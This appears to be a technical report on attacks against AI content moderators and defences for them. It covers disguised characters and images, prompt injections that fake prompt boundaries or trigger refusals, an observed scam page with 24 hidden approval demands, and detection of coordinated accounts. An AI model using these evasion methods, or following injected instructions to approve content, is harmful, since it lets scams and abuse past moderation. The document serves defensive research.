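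Finally, a moderator that judges items separately misses any meaning that depends on their combination. *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an attack on chatbots that splits a harmful request between a picture and text. When the researchers extracted the words from the pictures and ran a toxicity classifier on them, it labelled every sample harmless, because the words were harmless on their own.

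### Messages that only people notice

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026), a USENIX Security paper, provides the clearest measurement of the gap between what people see and what classifiers read. The attack it describes puts a short abusive message inside harmless text and uses spacing, emphasis and arrangement to make the message stand out to readers. The attacker has only black-box access, so they can submit text and see the verdict but can't inspect the model.

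The researchers tested thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI and open models such as Llama Guard 3. They also ran two rounds of user studies with 370 people in total, and participants in the second round had to type out any harmful words they found. People recognised the messages over 86% of the time, while the moderation systems' detection rate fell below 1% when the attacker could make three queries.

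That 1% depends heavily on allowing three queries. On a single attempt, detection ranged from zero to about 17%, depending on the system and the type of abuse. If a system catches 17% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it catches all three only 0.5% of the time. Four older classifiers, tested separately, caught 15–20% with one attempt and still 12–16% with three, probably because they kept catching the same messages.

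The recognition figure is probably higher than it would be for people scrolling through a feed, because Yang and colleagues had warned participants about harmful content and asked them to look for it. Guessing explains little of the result, because people who got the same warning but saw only harmless text reported harmful content about 3% of the time.

Changing the threshold gave little protection. Removing colour and other formatting before the model reads the text doesn't solve the problem either, since an attacker can still construct versions that about 80% of people recognise. Yang and colleagues say warning a model about the attack in its prompt generalises poorly. They suggest fine-tuning older classifiers on examples and, for a more lasting defence, building knowledge of the visual transformations into the model, but they don't measure how well either works. Both require access to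 the model's weights, so a platform that rents a moderation service has to wait for the vendor to apply them.

### What open weights give away

Attackers can use the weights as well. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) studied an attack that calculates how changing each word would affect a classifier's score, then substitutes similar words. The study trained four small classifiers, two on Wikipedia comments and two on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The attack reversed the verdict on 33–69% of 7,400 test items, depending on the classifier. The reversals included both toxic text classified as harmless and harmless text classified as toxic.

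The researchers then tried the successful attacks on Llama Guard 2, a larger moderation model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. Only 2–15% of them worked on it. When the researchers instead built the attack using Llama Guard 2's own weights, it succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen examples, or 80%.

The low transfer rate is less reassuring for a platform worried about evasion, because 19–42% of the attacks on toxic items carried over. The overall rate for the Wikipedia attacks was also low partly because Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before any attack, which left few correct decisions on toxic comments to overturn. Its safety categories don't cover ordinary rudeness.

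If a platform uses an open-weight moderator, attackers can search for a bypass on their own computers. The search uses up no accounts, leaves no rejected posts for the platform to notice, and isn't slowed by query limits. Fine-tuning the moderator on private data helps only partly, since *One Leak Away* (2025) found that attacks prepared on a public chat model can carry over to privately fine-tuned versions. Closed weights don't fully protect a platform either. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes training a model to imitate a closed moderation system from its answers.

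Open weights let the platform make the model changes that Yang and colleagues recommend. The platform could reasonably use the open model alongside a different, private model that can block posts on its own, and measure transfer between the two only on violating items.

### Normalising characters

To see what each defence adds, suppose a forum for a television mystery bans spoilers, and its classifier has learned to flag "the baker stole the trophy". A member tries to get this sentence past the classifier by replacing one letter of "baker" with a look-alike from another alphabet.

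Normalising means converting text to a standard form before the model reads it. The usual Unicode procedure, NFKC, simplifies variants such as full-width letters but leaves look-alikes from other alphabets unchanged, so the platform also needs a table that maps each look-alike to the letter it imitates. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a look-alike attack on a detector of AI-written text succeeded 41% of the time both before and after NFKC.

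A longer table can reverse more substitutions but also cause more errors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which also studied detectors of AI-written text, compared a table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list. The full list reversed 98% of the substitutions and the short table 62%. But the full list also altered 15% of documents that nobody had disguised, compared with 3% for the short table. It increased false accusations against human writers in four of nine detectors, while the short table increased them in none. Removing zero-width characters was much safer and restored 97% of the attacked documents exactly.

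Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found that disguises changed two-thirds fewer of a Polish safety classifier's verdicts when the text was normalised first. They tested only disguises they generated themselves, so an attacker who studies the table could create more effective ones.

Normalisation takes almost no compute, but the platform should apply it when classifying content, not to the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that normalising the training data removes disguised examples that a model could have learned from. The platform should also keep the original text, because a table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a Russian sentence. Applying the table only to words that mix alphabets avoids most of this damage.

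On the forum, normalisation restores "baker" and the classifier flags the post. The member then puts the sentence in a picture, where there are no characters to normalise.

### Judging the rendered image

The platform can render the whole post as readers will see it and give the result to a model that accepts images. This catches the spoiler in the picture. It might also catch some of the messages in the study by Yang and colleagues, who tested only text moderation.

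Having models read disguised writing as images gives mixed results. When Wang and colleagues replaced parts of Chinese characters with symbols from other scripts, models kept 76% of their correct decisions when reading text and 81% when reading images. When they split characters into Chinese components, the figures were 84% for text and 78% for images. The comparison is approximate because two of the 12 models couldn't accept images. An image is therefore more useful as a second reading than as a replacement for the text. Warning the models about disguised characters helped by less than two points in every case.

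An attacker can also disguise words within an image. For *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,700 images with harmful messages that at least two of three annotators could read. GPT-5 let 98.6% of them through, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5%, and four versions of Qwen3-VL 88–92%. These models are more than a year old, but the reasons they failed still matter. In most of the images, the models usually failed to extract the text. In the rest, which hid the meaning more than the letters, Gemini transcribed 64% of the messages but still let 84% of the images through, so better text recognition would do little for this group.

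Images also cost more to process. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that the main commercial services typically charge about ten times as much for an image as for the text it replaces. In its tests on AI agents, the total cost never more than doubled, because instructions made up most of each prompt. The same should hold for a moderator with a long written policy. Models can also misread exact strings, such as identifiers, in images. One wrong character in a scam post's web address could stop it from matching a list of known fraudulent sites, which is another reason to keep the original text.

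### Adding conversation and account context

The forum member next posts a photograph of a loaf of bread with the caption "guilty!" in a discussion titled "Who took the trophy?". The photograph and caption each reveal nothing alone, but together they give away the answer in that discussion. The moderator needs the photograph, caption and title in the same prompt to recognise the spoiler.

Context is also the obvious fix for posts that nobody could judge in isolation. Wang and colleagues gave a separate label to posts whose target, attitude or meaning was too unclear for a stable verdict. Even with that label, their annotators often disagreed at first about how to label a post. A model that must decide immediately may wrongly remove such posts.

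Each addition makes the prompt longer and gives outsiders another place to put instructions to the model. Account history can show that a member often jokes about bread, but it carries a further risk because it also gives the model more information about who is writing. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when the text stated a person's race, but judged people more negatively when dialect alone implied it.

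Context helps only if the platform collects the right posts. If one account posts the loaf and an apparently unrelated account posts "guilty!" elsewhere, a classifier whose prompt is built from a single discussion will miss the connection.

### Training on disguised examples

Adversarial training adds disguised examples, with the correct labels, to a classifier's training data. Furniturewala and Zubiaga retrained their four classifiers on three ordinary examples for every altered one.

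| Model and data | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after | Accuracy on attacks before | Accuracy on attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 94.9% | 88.7% | 0% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia comments | 94.5% | 83.6% | 0% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% | 82.9% | 0.2% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% | 86.5% | 0% | 58.9% |

The starting figures for attacks are close to zero because the researchers kept only attacks that had worked. Retraining improved those figures on ToxiGen without reducing accuracy on unaltered text. On Wikipedia comments, the improvement came with a loss of accuracy that is more serious than the table suggests. Only 7.9% of those comments were toxic, so a classifier that approved everything would have scored 92%, which is better than either retrained model.

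The researchers also tried switching off one or two attention heads, which are small components inside the model. On the Wikipedia data, this raised accuracy on attacked comments to 66% for BERT and 73% for RoBERTa and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. But the results depended on the mix of comments. As the share of toxic comments rose from 10% to 90%, RoBERTa's loss in ordinary accuracy grew from 1.7 points to 37, while its gain on attacked comments shrank from 87 points to 10. These figures imply that the change mainly made the model flag fewer comments. It corrected errors on permitted comments that the attack had made look toxic, but did almost nothing to catch toxic comments that the attack had got through. It could help against smearing but would make evasion easier.

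Training worked better on images, at least when the disguises were familiar. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on half of their images and tested it on the other half. The attack success rate fell from 95% to 13.5%, but the false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 8.2%, which is 6,600 more wrongful flags for every 100,000 permitted images. The share of messages the model could transcribe rose by only ten percentage points. Li and colleagues infer that it had mostly learned what disguised images look like, so it might miss a new kind of disguise and flag an innocent image that resembles a familiar one.

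The forum faces a small version of this problem when fans start calling the culprit "Flour". If the classifier's new training examples contain the word only in spoilers, it will start removing recipes that mention flour. The training set also needs permitted posts about flour, and the forum will have to add new examples when fans change the nickname.

### Sending disagreements to people

The forum can now get separate verdicts on a post's original text, its normalised text, its rendered image and the post in context, and can send the post to a person when they differ. For example, if the text classifier passes "guilty!" but the model given the photograph and discussion title flags it, a volunteer who has seen the programme decides.

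Comparing the outputs of dissimilar models works well against attacks built for one of them. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), attackers with access to a model's weights altered safe images so that the model flagged them 76–86% of the time. Another model flagged only 0.7–3.7% of the altered images. A platform that compared two of these models would have noticed nearly all of the successful attacks.

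Looking for disagreement between models works badly when they miss the same content. GPT-5 flagged 1.4% of the images collected by Li and colleagues and Gemini flagged 15.5%, so the two disagreed on at most 17% and both missed at least 83%. To find such cases, a platform also has to have people review a random sample of the posts that every model approved, displayed as users see them rather than as extracted text.

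Human review is the most expensive of these defences. If verdicts differ on 2% of a million daily posts, reviewers receive 20,000 posts a day. At one minute each, that is about 42 eight-hour shifts. An attacker can add to the queue by posting odd but harmless text, so the platform should rank disagreements by possible harm and by how many people will see the post.

### People with innocent reasons to write differently

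All of these defences look for departures from ordinary writing, and what counts as ordinary depends on the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research that found tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled "offensive". In another study, a widely used service scored a significant number of prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Classifiers can make the same mistake with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, because the words alone don't show who is speaking to whom. More labelling won't necessarily correct these errors. The review also cites evidence that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

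Ghimire (*How AI Fails*, 2025) found that a popular open toxicity model scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". He argues that the greater harm comes from the threshold people set. If the 1.8 ratio held for a particular permitted post, a score of 0.3 in standard American English would become 0.54 in African American English, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5.

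Some people disguise permitted words because they expect the platform to remove their posts wrongly. Someone mourning a friend's suicide, for example, may write "unalive". If the platform treats the disguise as evidence of a violation, it removes the post and gives other users a reason to disguise more of their words. The removed posts can then enter the training data as examples of evasion.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual writing itself as a sign of harm. A platform should reread a disguised post but not count the disguise toward the verdict. If a forum member writes "b@ker" in a bread recipe after the spoiler filter removed an earlier recipe, the system should restore the word, recognize the post as a recipe and leave it up. Adversarial training should include permitted posts with the same disguises, and reviewers who know the dialect or community should judge a sample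 of the system's removals.

The platform also has to measure errors separately for each group, because an average can hide them. If posts in one dialect make up 2% of permitted posts and a new defence raises their false positive rate from 1% to 3%, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.04%.

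## Stopping posts from giving instructions to the moderating model

An LLM moderator that reads pictures, disguised letters and surrounding comments can better see what people see, but it also reads any instructions someone has put there. A platform can make the model less likely to follow those instructions, and it can limit the damage when the model does. Only the limits can be guaranteed, because ordinary software enforces them.

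### How a post gets into the prompt

The platform's software builds each prompt by joining pieces of text. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) use the sandwich technique, which puts the task and rules first, then the content, then a short reminder of the task. For a suspected scam advert, the prompt would contain the fraud policy, the advert, and a closing instruction to label it. The reminder helps even when nobody is attacking, because the model may stop following the task when the content is long.

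The model receives the policy and the post as one sequence, and only its training leads it to treat them differently. Software can at least stop a post from faking the boundary between them, by marking the boundary with reserved special tokens and deleting those tokens from posts.

Some systems lack even that protection. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, studied Shieldstral, a small moderation model whose prompt marks the question and the content with plain-text labels that a post can also contain. Kanwat took 75 harmful requests that the model had flagged, left them unchanged, and added text that imitated a second question and a harmless item to judge. The model passed all 75. Adding a directive to disregard the preceding text instead got none of them through. In a follow-up test on 39 requests, the imitation failed every time when the added item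 was also harmful. The model had apparently judged the wrong item rather than followed an instruction, which would explain why telling it to ignore instructions in the content didn't stop the attack.

Separating the policy from posts more strongly does not solve the problem. In gpt-oss-safeguard, an open moderation model from OpenAI, the policy sits in a system message that posts can't write to, and OpenAI trained the model to give such messages priority. An imitation fitted to the model's format still made it clear 72% of the harmful items it had flagged, and the most effective of 52 types of attack made it clear all of them. Across the five models in Kanwat's benchmark, the most effective type for each model got 93–100% of flagged items cleared. Kanwat identified these types after seeing the results, so a real attacker would need some attempts to find the best one for a given model.

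### A wrong verdict, a refusal or no usable answer

The obvious aim of an injection is to change the verdict, for example so that a scam advert is labelled "permitted". An injection can also make the model refuse to judge the post, for example by making the task look unsafe, so that the model returns an apology instead of a label. Or it can make the model produce output that the software can't use, such as text that reaches the length limit without giving a label.

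If a platform publishes posts immediately and removes them only when the moderating model returns "violation", a refusal or a timeout has the same effect as approval. An attacker can then keep a post up just by preventing the model from returning a verdict.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, hid one-line instructions in Word documents and asked seven chat services to summarise the documents. An instruction to refuse worked on three services, and one to describe the document unfavourably worked on five. Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT 4o resisted both. The test was small and the models are old, but an injection that biases the model's assessment of a post is a particular worry for moderation because it could change the decision in a close case while the output looks normal.

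### Injections found outside the laboratory

In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page written to fool an AI moderator. *Fooling AI Agents*, which the team published the following March, calls it their first observed case of "AI-based ad review evasion". The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. Its code contained 24 injection attempts, which repeated the same demand for approval but hid it from visitors in many different ways. The attackers had labelled these methods in the code. Using so many gave them a chance of success if a filter missed just one.

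Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker, although a heading in the article calls this case a "bypass". The page shows only that an attacker tried, and thought the attempt worth some effort. Bypassing AI moderation was the aim of 9.5% of the injections in the team's data, compared with 28.6% for producing irrelevant output and 14.2% for destroying data.

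On the wider web, injections are rare and mostly have other purposes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for about 4,000 known phrases and variants. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources brought the total to nearly 15,400. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates, and only 1.4% came from user interactions such as comments.

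Many of the people who wrote injections were defending themselves. About 4,100 injections were meant to stop AI systems from reusing content or personal information, and 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Only about 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. A platform that treated every injection as a violation would therefore punish people who had put a line in their profile to catch bots.

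Google scanned several versions of the same archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were crude. The archive leaves out most social media, so neither project can show how often people put injections in posts. Searching for known phrases also misses disguised injections and ones written for a particular platform's moderator.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that had to summarise the pages. The models complied in 1.6% of 5,200 trials. The rate was 3.9% when software had reduced the page to plain text, and reached 8% for small models given that text. It was 1.1% when the model received either the HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. Stripping out the markup also removes the clues that a sentence was hidden.

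An ad checker should therefore identify the text visitors can see before it discards the markup. It can examine hidden text separately. This helps less with ordinary posts because users usually can't write HTML, so any injection has to be in the visible text, an image or a profile field.

### A bot detector under injection

Orenstein and Birman tested injections on a real moderation task, detecting bot accounts from their profiles and tweets. They used 2,000 Twitter accounts, half of them bots, and three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The prompt required a one-word answer. Before any attack, Mistral labeled almost every account human and caught under 5% of bots, so the other two models' results are more informative.

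The researchers added three kinds of injection to the bots' tweets, corresponding to the three effects described above.

| Injection added to bots' tweets | Llama accuracy | Bots Llama caught, of 1,000 | Gemma accuracy | Bots Gemma caught, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 993 | 89.3% | 865 |
| Asks for a different verdict | 47.3% | 123 | 46.1% | 1 |
| Tries to trigger a refusal | 56.9% | 314 | 47.1% | 21 |
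| Tries to cause endless output | 42.1% | 19 | 46.8% | 16 |

Accuracy understates the damage because it also counts the human accounts, which the models still classified as they had before. Llama's accuracy would have been 41% even if it had missed every bot.

The next table shows Llama's accuracy under each injection when the researchers added a defence to the prompt.

| Defence added to Llama's prompt | Different verdict | Refusal | Endless output | Average |
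|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 56.9% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| General warning about manipulation | 39.4% | 5.1% | 72.2% | 38.9% |
| Warning with examples | 63.4% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 25.1% |
| Description of typical signs of manipulation | 72.1% | 89.2% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| Task with a known answer | 63.4% | 98.3% | 97.2% | 86.3% |

Two of the warnings lowered accuracy on average. Random guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 2% or 5% probably means that the study counted refusals and other unusable answers as errors. Mentioning manipulation may have made the model more likely to refuse, which was the purpose of the injection.

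Including the known-answer task in the prompt was the best defence for Llama, but with it Gemma and Mistral labelled about 97% of human accounts as bots. A platform that changes models, as Meta told its staff to do, can't assume that a prompt tested on the old model will work on the new one.

No single defence worked everywhere, so Orenstein and Birman built an ensemble. Several detectors based on the three models vote on whether an account's content shows manipulation. If they detect it, the system adds defensive instructions before the final classification. Otherwise, the system classifies the account using the ordinary prompt, so an attacker who fools the detectors faces no further defence.

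According to the study, accuracy fell from 90% to 73% under attack and recovered to 86% with the ensemble, at a false positive rate of 13%. But the 73% matches the average for Llama and Gemma under the study's rewriting attacks, in which a model rephrases a bot's tweets to make them sound more human. The same two models averaged 48% under injection, so the recovery to 86% doesn't show how much accuracy the ensemble restores after an injection attack.

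The evidence on rewriting is also limited. The researchers tried four ways of rewriting tweets but tested their individual defences against only the simplest, a bare request to make the tweets sound more legitimate. They chose the parts of the ensemble by how well each had done in these experiments, and the study describes no attack designed to beat the finished system.

A false positive rate of 13% is high for a platform where most accounts belong to people. If 5% of 100,000 accounts were bots, the ensemble would catch about 4,275 of them and wrongly flag 12,350 people, for a precision of 26%. Platforms could use the ensemble to help choose accounts for further checks, but they shouldn't use it to ban accounts.

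All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones would probably resist such plain injections much better. In the web study, closed models such as GPT complied in only five of 800 trials. Orenstein and Birman's results are more useful as a warning that a sensible-looking defence can backfire. Small differences between defences mean little, because when the researchers repeated the test without attacks about six months later, Llama's accuracy had fallen by six points and Gemma's by ten.

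### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Markers and reminders | With reserved tokens, a post can't forge the border | The model may still follow text inside the border |
| Known-answer check | Nothing, though a failed check is a warning | The injection may leave the check alone |
| Separate injection detector | Nothing, though an alarm is a warning | It can miss injections and flag innocent posts |
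| Training the model to ignore instructions in posts | Nothing, though attacks succeed less often | A determined search may find an exception |
| Scoring model with no policy in its input | A post can't rewrite the policy | Added text can still change the score |
| Fixed output labels | The software acts only on a permitted label | The label may be wrong |
| No tools or private data | The model can't leak secrets or take other actions | The verdict may be wrong |
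| Human review of malformed output | A refusal never counts as approval | Attackers can fill the review queue |

### Markers, checks and detectors

Spotlighting is a well-known way of marking untrusted text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), it reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2% in its developers' tests, but the developers warned that attackers who learn a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. Using a new random marker for each prompt makes imitation much harder and adds almost no overhead. Platforms should do this, but they should not expect it to do much against an attacker who keeps searching for wording that works. When Kanwat attacked a specially trained moderator using a search guided by the model's score, the attack succeeded on 34 of 50 items even with reserved markers, down from 47 without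 them.

A known-answer check gives the model a trivial extra task. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a version in which the model must repeat a particular word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. The check can miss an injection if the model repeats the word and also follows the injected instruction. Mistral often answered the original question and the injected one together.

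The check also misses false statements that contain no instruction. An advert might claim that a compliance team has already approved it, and the model could believe the claim while completing every task correctly. However, *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Thornton in which comments saying that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. The platform's database is the safest source for facts like prior approval, and the platform can instruct the model in its policy to ignore any claims about them in the post.

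Separate detectors can mistake innocent text for an attack. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* also gives a prompt for a model that cleans the input by treating any text containing instructions as unsafe and removing the instructions. On a social platform, this would remove instructions from recipes, petitions and appeals to phone a politician. It would also alter the evidence, since "send the money to this account" may be the sentence that makes a post a scam.

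Posts about prompt injection are another source of false alarms. Most of the matches in Google's first, simple search were harmless, many of them in research papers and security articles. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of the phrases they matched in the web crawl. Purpose-built detectors also flag harmless text often enough that the developers of one, InjecGuard, made reducing these errors a design goal, according to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025).

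An LLM used as a detector can be manipulated by the injections it is meant to detect. Orenstein and Birman asked Llama whether an account's content contained manipulation. It caught 98% of the injections meant to change the verdict, with a 12% false positive rate, but only 0.1% of those meant to trigger a refusal, perhaps because the detector refused too. Detecting an injection may not protect the verdict if the same model then gives the verdict. Khodayari and colleagues saw six cases in which a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

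An alarm is still a good reason to have a different model or a person decide whether the post itself breaks the rules.

### Training the model to ignore the post's instructions

Developers can train a model on examples in which the content contains instructions and the correct response continues the original task. The published methods StruQ and SecAlign combine this training with reserved markers and a filter that deletes those markers from untrusted text. Both reduced the success rate of handwritten injections to close to zero. SecAlign also withstood an automated search that had succeeded against StruQ about 60% of the time.

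In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) then designed a search that uses a model's internal attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others. The search looks for tokens that draw attention towards the injected instruction and away from everything else. With about 25 extra tokens, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases against a Mistral model protected by SecAlign and 57% against a Llama 3 model.

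These attackers had the model's weights and knew the complete prompt. Someone posting to a platform with a private model has neither, and would have to rely on trial and error or on attacks that transfer from other models. If the platform uses an open-weight moderator, the weights are public and only the prompt is secret.

Kanwat trained Shieldstral specifically for moderation, teaching it to score a whole text at least as high as its most harmful part, so that adding harmless text would not lower the score. Attack success fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, even for types of attack left out of the training. The score-guided search still beat the trained model on 47 of 50 items, usually by putting the imitation before the harmful request instead of after it. On 26 of those 47, it also found harmless text that worked without any imitation.

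A platform could apply the same principle without retraining by splitting a long post into parts, scoring each in its own prompt and keeping the highest score. This needs more model calls and loses context. A sentence that a post quotes in order to condemn it may look hateful on its own, so the platform should review the whole post when one part scores high.

### Reading developers' injection scores

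Developers sometimes publish injection results in a model's technical report or its system card, a document about safety testing. For gpt-oss-safeguard, Kanwat quotes a score of 0.512, where higher is better, on a test in which a user message tries to make the model say "access granted". This suggests weak resistance, but the test differs from moderation, where the model must resist instructions in the posts it is judging.

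Tests of chatbots and agents usually count an attack as successful when the model does something conspicuous, such as revealing a secret or misusing a tool. Training can teach a model to be wary of such actions. A fooled moderator, by contrast, answers "permitted", which is the right answer for most posts. Kanwat's attack didn't contain a command that the model could have resisted. Resistance also carries over poorly from one task to another, as the contests run by Jain and colleagues showed.

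A good score in a system card is therefore a reason to consider a model, but the platform still has to measure the rate for its own policies and prompt, against attackers who adapt to them. It will also have to repeat the measurement. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

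### Limits that software can enforce

A conventional classifier doesn't take a policy as input, so a post has no policy to replace. If one runs alongside the LLM and can block the worst content on its own, an injection aimed at the LLM isn't enough to get that content through. Posts can still evade the classifier. Llama Guard 3 uses a fixed list of harm categories instead of a policy the platform writes, yet in Kanwat's tests 41% of the items it had flagged passed when harmless text followed them.

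Some scoring models also inherit weaknesses from the language models they were built on. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) studied models that grade answers with yes or no. Short additions made six of these judges accept wrong answers more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations tested, and the same additions fooled a large model that outputs only a score. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites success rates of 89–99% for injections optimised by automated search. The judges mostly graded quality or correctness, so the percentages may not apply to moderation, but they show that restricting a model to a one-word or numerical answer does little to prevent wrong answers.

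Fixed labels let software recognise a failure. It can accept "permitted" or "violation" and reject everything else, including a refusal. But some tools force the model to choose one of the allowed labels, so what would have been a refusal becomes a valid-looking verdict. A third label, "unable to judge", gives the model another option, and the software should treat it like any other failure.

The post may also have influenced the model's written reason. A reviewer who reads that reason or a summary before the post could adopt the attacker's description of the post. Showing reviewers the post first, as users see it, is safer.

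Limiting what the model can access prevents injections from causing worse harm than a wrong verdict. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that injections do more harm the more privileges the AI has. The risk is low if the model can only summarise, and higher if it can send emails or make payments. A moderating model rarely needs such powers. If it has to judge the page an advert links to, a separate program can fetch the page and pass on the contents.

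Private data should stay out of the prompt as well. Lian and colleagues got Grok 3 to take a password from earlier in a conversation and put it in a link. An LLM moderator should start a new conversation for each post, so that it has no data from other users to leak. Batching is risky for a similar reason. Putting 20 posts in one prompt saves money because the model processes the policy only once, but an injection in one post could change the verdicts on the other 19.

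### When the moderator gives no usable answer

A system fails closed if a missing verdict leads to more checks instead of publication. Platforms already send unclear cases to human reviewers, and a post belongs in the same queue if the model refuses to judge it or gives a malformed answer. Until someone reviews the post, the platform can hold it or limit its reach.

Retrying until the model returns a valid label gives an injection more chances to succeed. Suppose an injection has a 5% chance of producing "permitted" on each try and otherwise produces nonsense. If the software allows three retries, the attacker's chance of success rises to 19%. One retry after a network fault is reasonable, but a refusal should go straight to another model or a person.

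A long post can cause moderation to fail even if it contains no instructions. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, 26% of trials with the raw web response and 20% of those with HTML ended in an error, mainly because the input was too long for the model. Silently cutting off the excess would be worse, because an attacker could put the violation after the cut. The platform can set a length limit well within its model's capacity and judge longer posts in parts.

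Failing closed can also help someone who wants to silence another user. If the prompt includes the comments under a post, an attacker can write a comment that makes the model refuse, and the platform then holds the victim's post. Before holding a post, the software should have the model judge it again without the comments. If the model then gives a normal answer, the platform can leave the post up and hold the comment instead.

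Anyone with cheap accounts can also lengthen the review queue by posting obvious injections. Reviewers can deal first with posts from established accounts and anything that suggests immediate danger. Held posts from new accounts with no followers can wait, since they reach nobody in the meantime.

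## Detecting coordinated accounts whose posts look acceptable

An AI moderator that saw everything people see and ignored every injected instruction would still approve most of a covert network's posts. In a talk on OpenAI's community forum, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for the company, described a pre-AI Russian "troll farm". A couple of hundred people in St Petersburg ran its accounts, which posed as Americans. He said most of their posts made no false claims and were not particularly hateful. A post that praises a candidate breaks no content rule, and a platform that removed such posts would silence many real supporters.

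The same is true of newer operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that joined an argument Americans were already having.

As with the Iranian network that Meta disrupted, the evidence has to come from comparing accounts. If one person controls 50 accounts, the sign is that they behave alike in ways that 50 strangers' accounts wouldn't.

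### Building a similarity network

The standard method comes from *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* by Pacheco and colleagues (2021). It links accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain, then looks for groups of linked accounts.

Investigators start by choosing a trace to compare across accounts, such as the links they share, the images they post, their wording, the times they are active or the posts they repost. A good trace is one that unrelated accounts rarely have in common.

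They then give rare traces more weight. Two accounts that both share the day's biggest news story have little in common, while two that share an obscure blog post may have a lot. A common formula gives a link that n of N accounts have shared a weight of

w = ln(N/n)

The next step is to calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. With cosine similarity, a standard measure, this is

similarity = (sum of w² over the links both shared) / √(sum of w² over A's links × sum of w² over B's links)

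The similarity score is 0 for accounts that share no links and 1 for accounts with identical lists of links. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) compared accounts' reposts this way in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*.

Very active accounts match many others by accident, so their match counts need a correction. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), a study of Telegram channels, divides the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts. Two news channels with 400 posts each and 20 matches score 0.05, while two small channels with 40 posts each and 20 matches score 0.5. Without the correction, large news channels ranked above the planted campaigns, because outlets that cover the same events publish similar posts.

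Most pairs of accounts have some similarity, so investigators keep only the pairs whose similarity is improbable. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the 2019 British election that kept the top 1% of similarity scores. A fixed percentage is convenient, but it always flags some accounts as coordinated, even when none are. It is safer to estimate how many ties innocent accounts would produce and set the threshold above that. The study also compared only the most influential users. Comparing all 1.18 million accounts would have meant about 700 billion pairs, but a shortlist can leave out the small accounts that a network uses for amplification.

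Software then searches the remaining ties for clusters, which people need to investigate because a tie shows that accounts are similar but not why. For example, OpenAI found an account in one Chinese operation posting images that accounts in another had already shared, but judged the overlap insufficient to establish a connection between the two operations.

### An example with shared links

Suppose 10,000 accounts each share ten links, drawn at random from the same 1,000. They form about 50 million pairs. Two accounts have 0.1 links in common on average, and the probability that a pair has exactly k in common is

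C(10, k) × C(990, 10 − k) / C(1000, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance of three or more common links is about one in 12,000. That sounds small, but among 50 million pairs it produces about 4,200 innocent ones. Requiring four links leaves about 52 innocent pairs, and requiring five leaves fewer than one.

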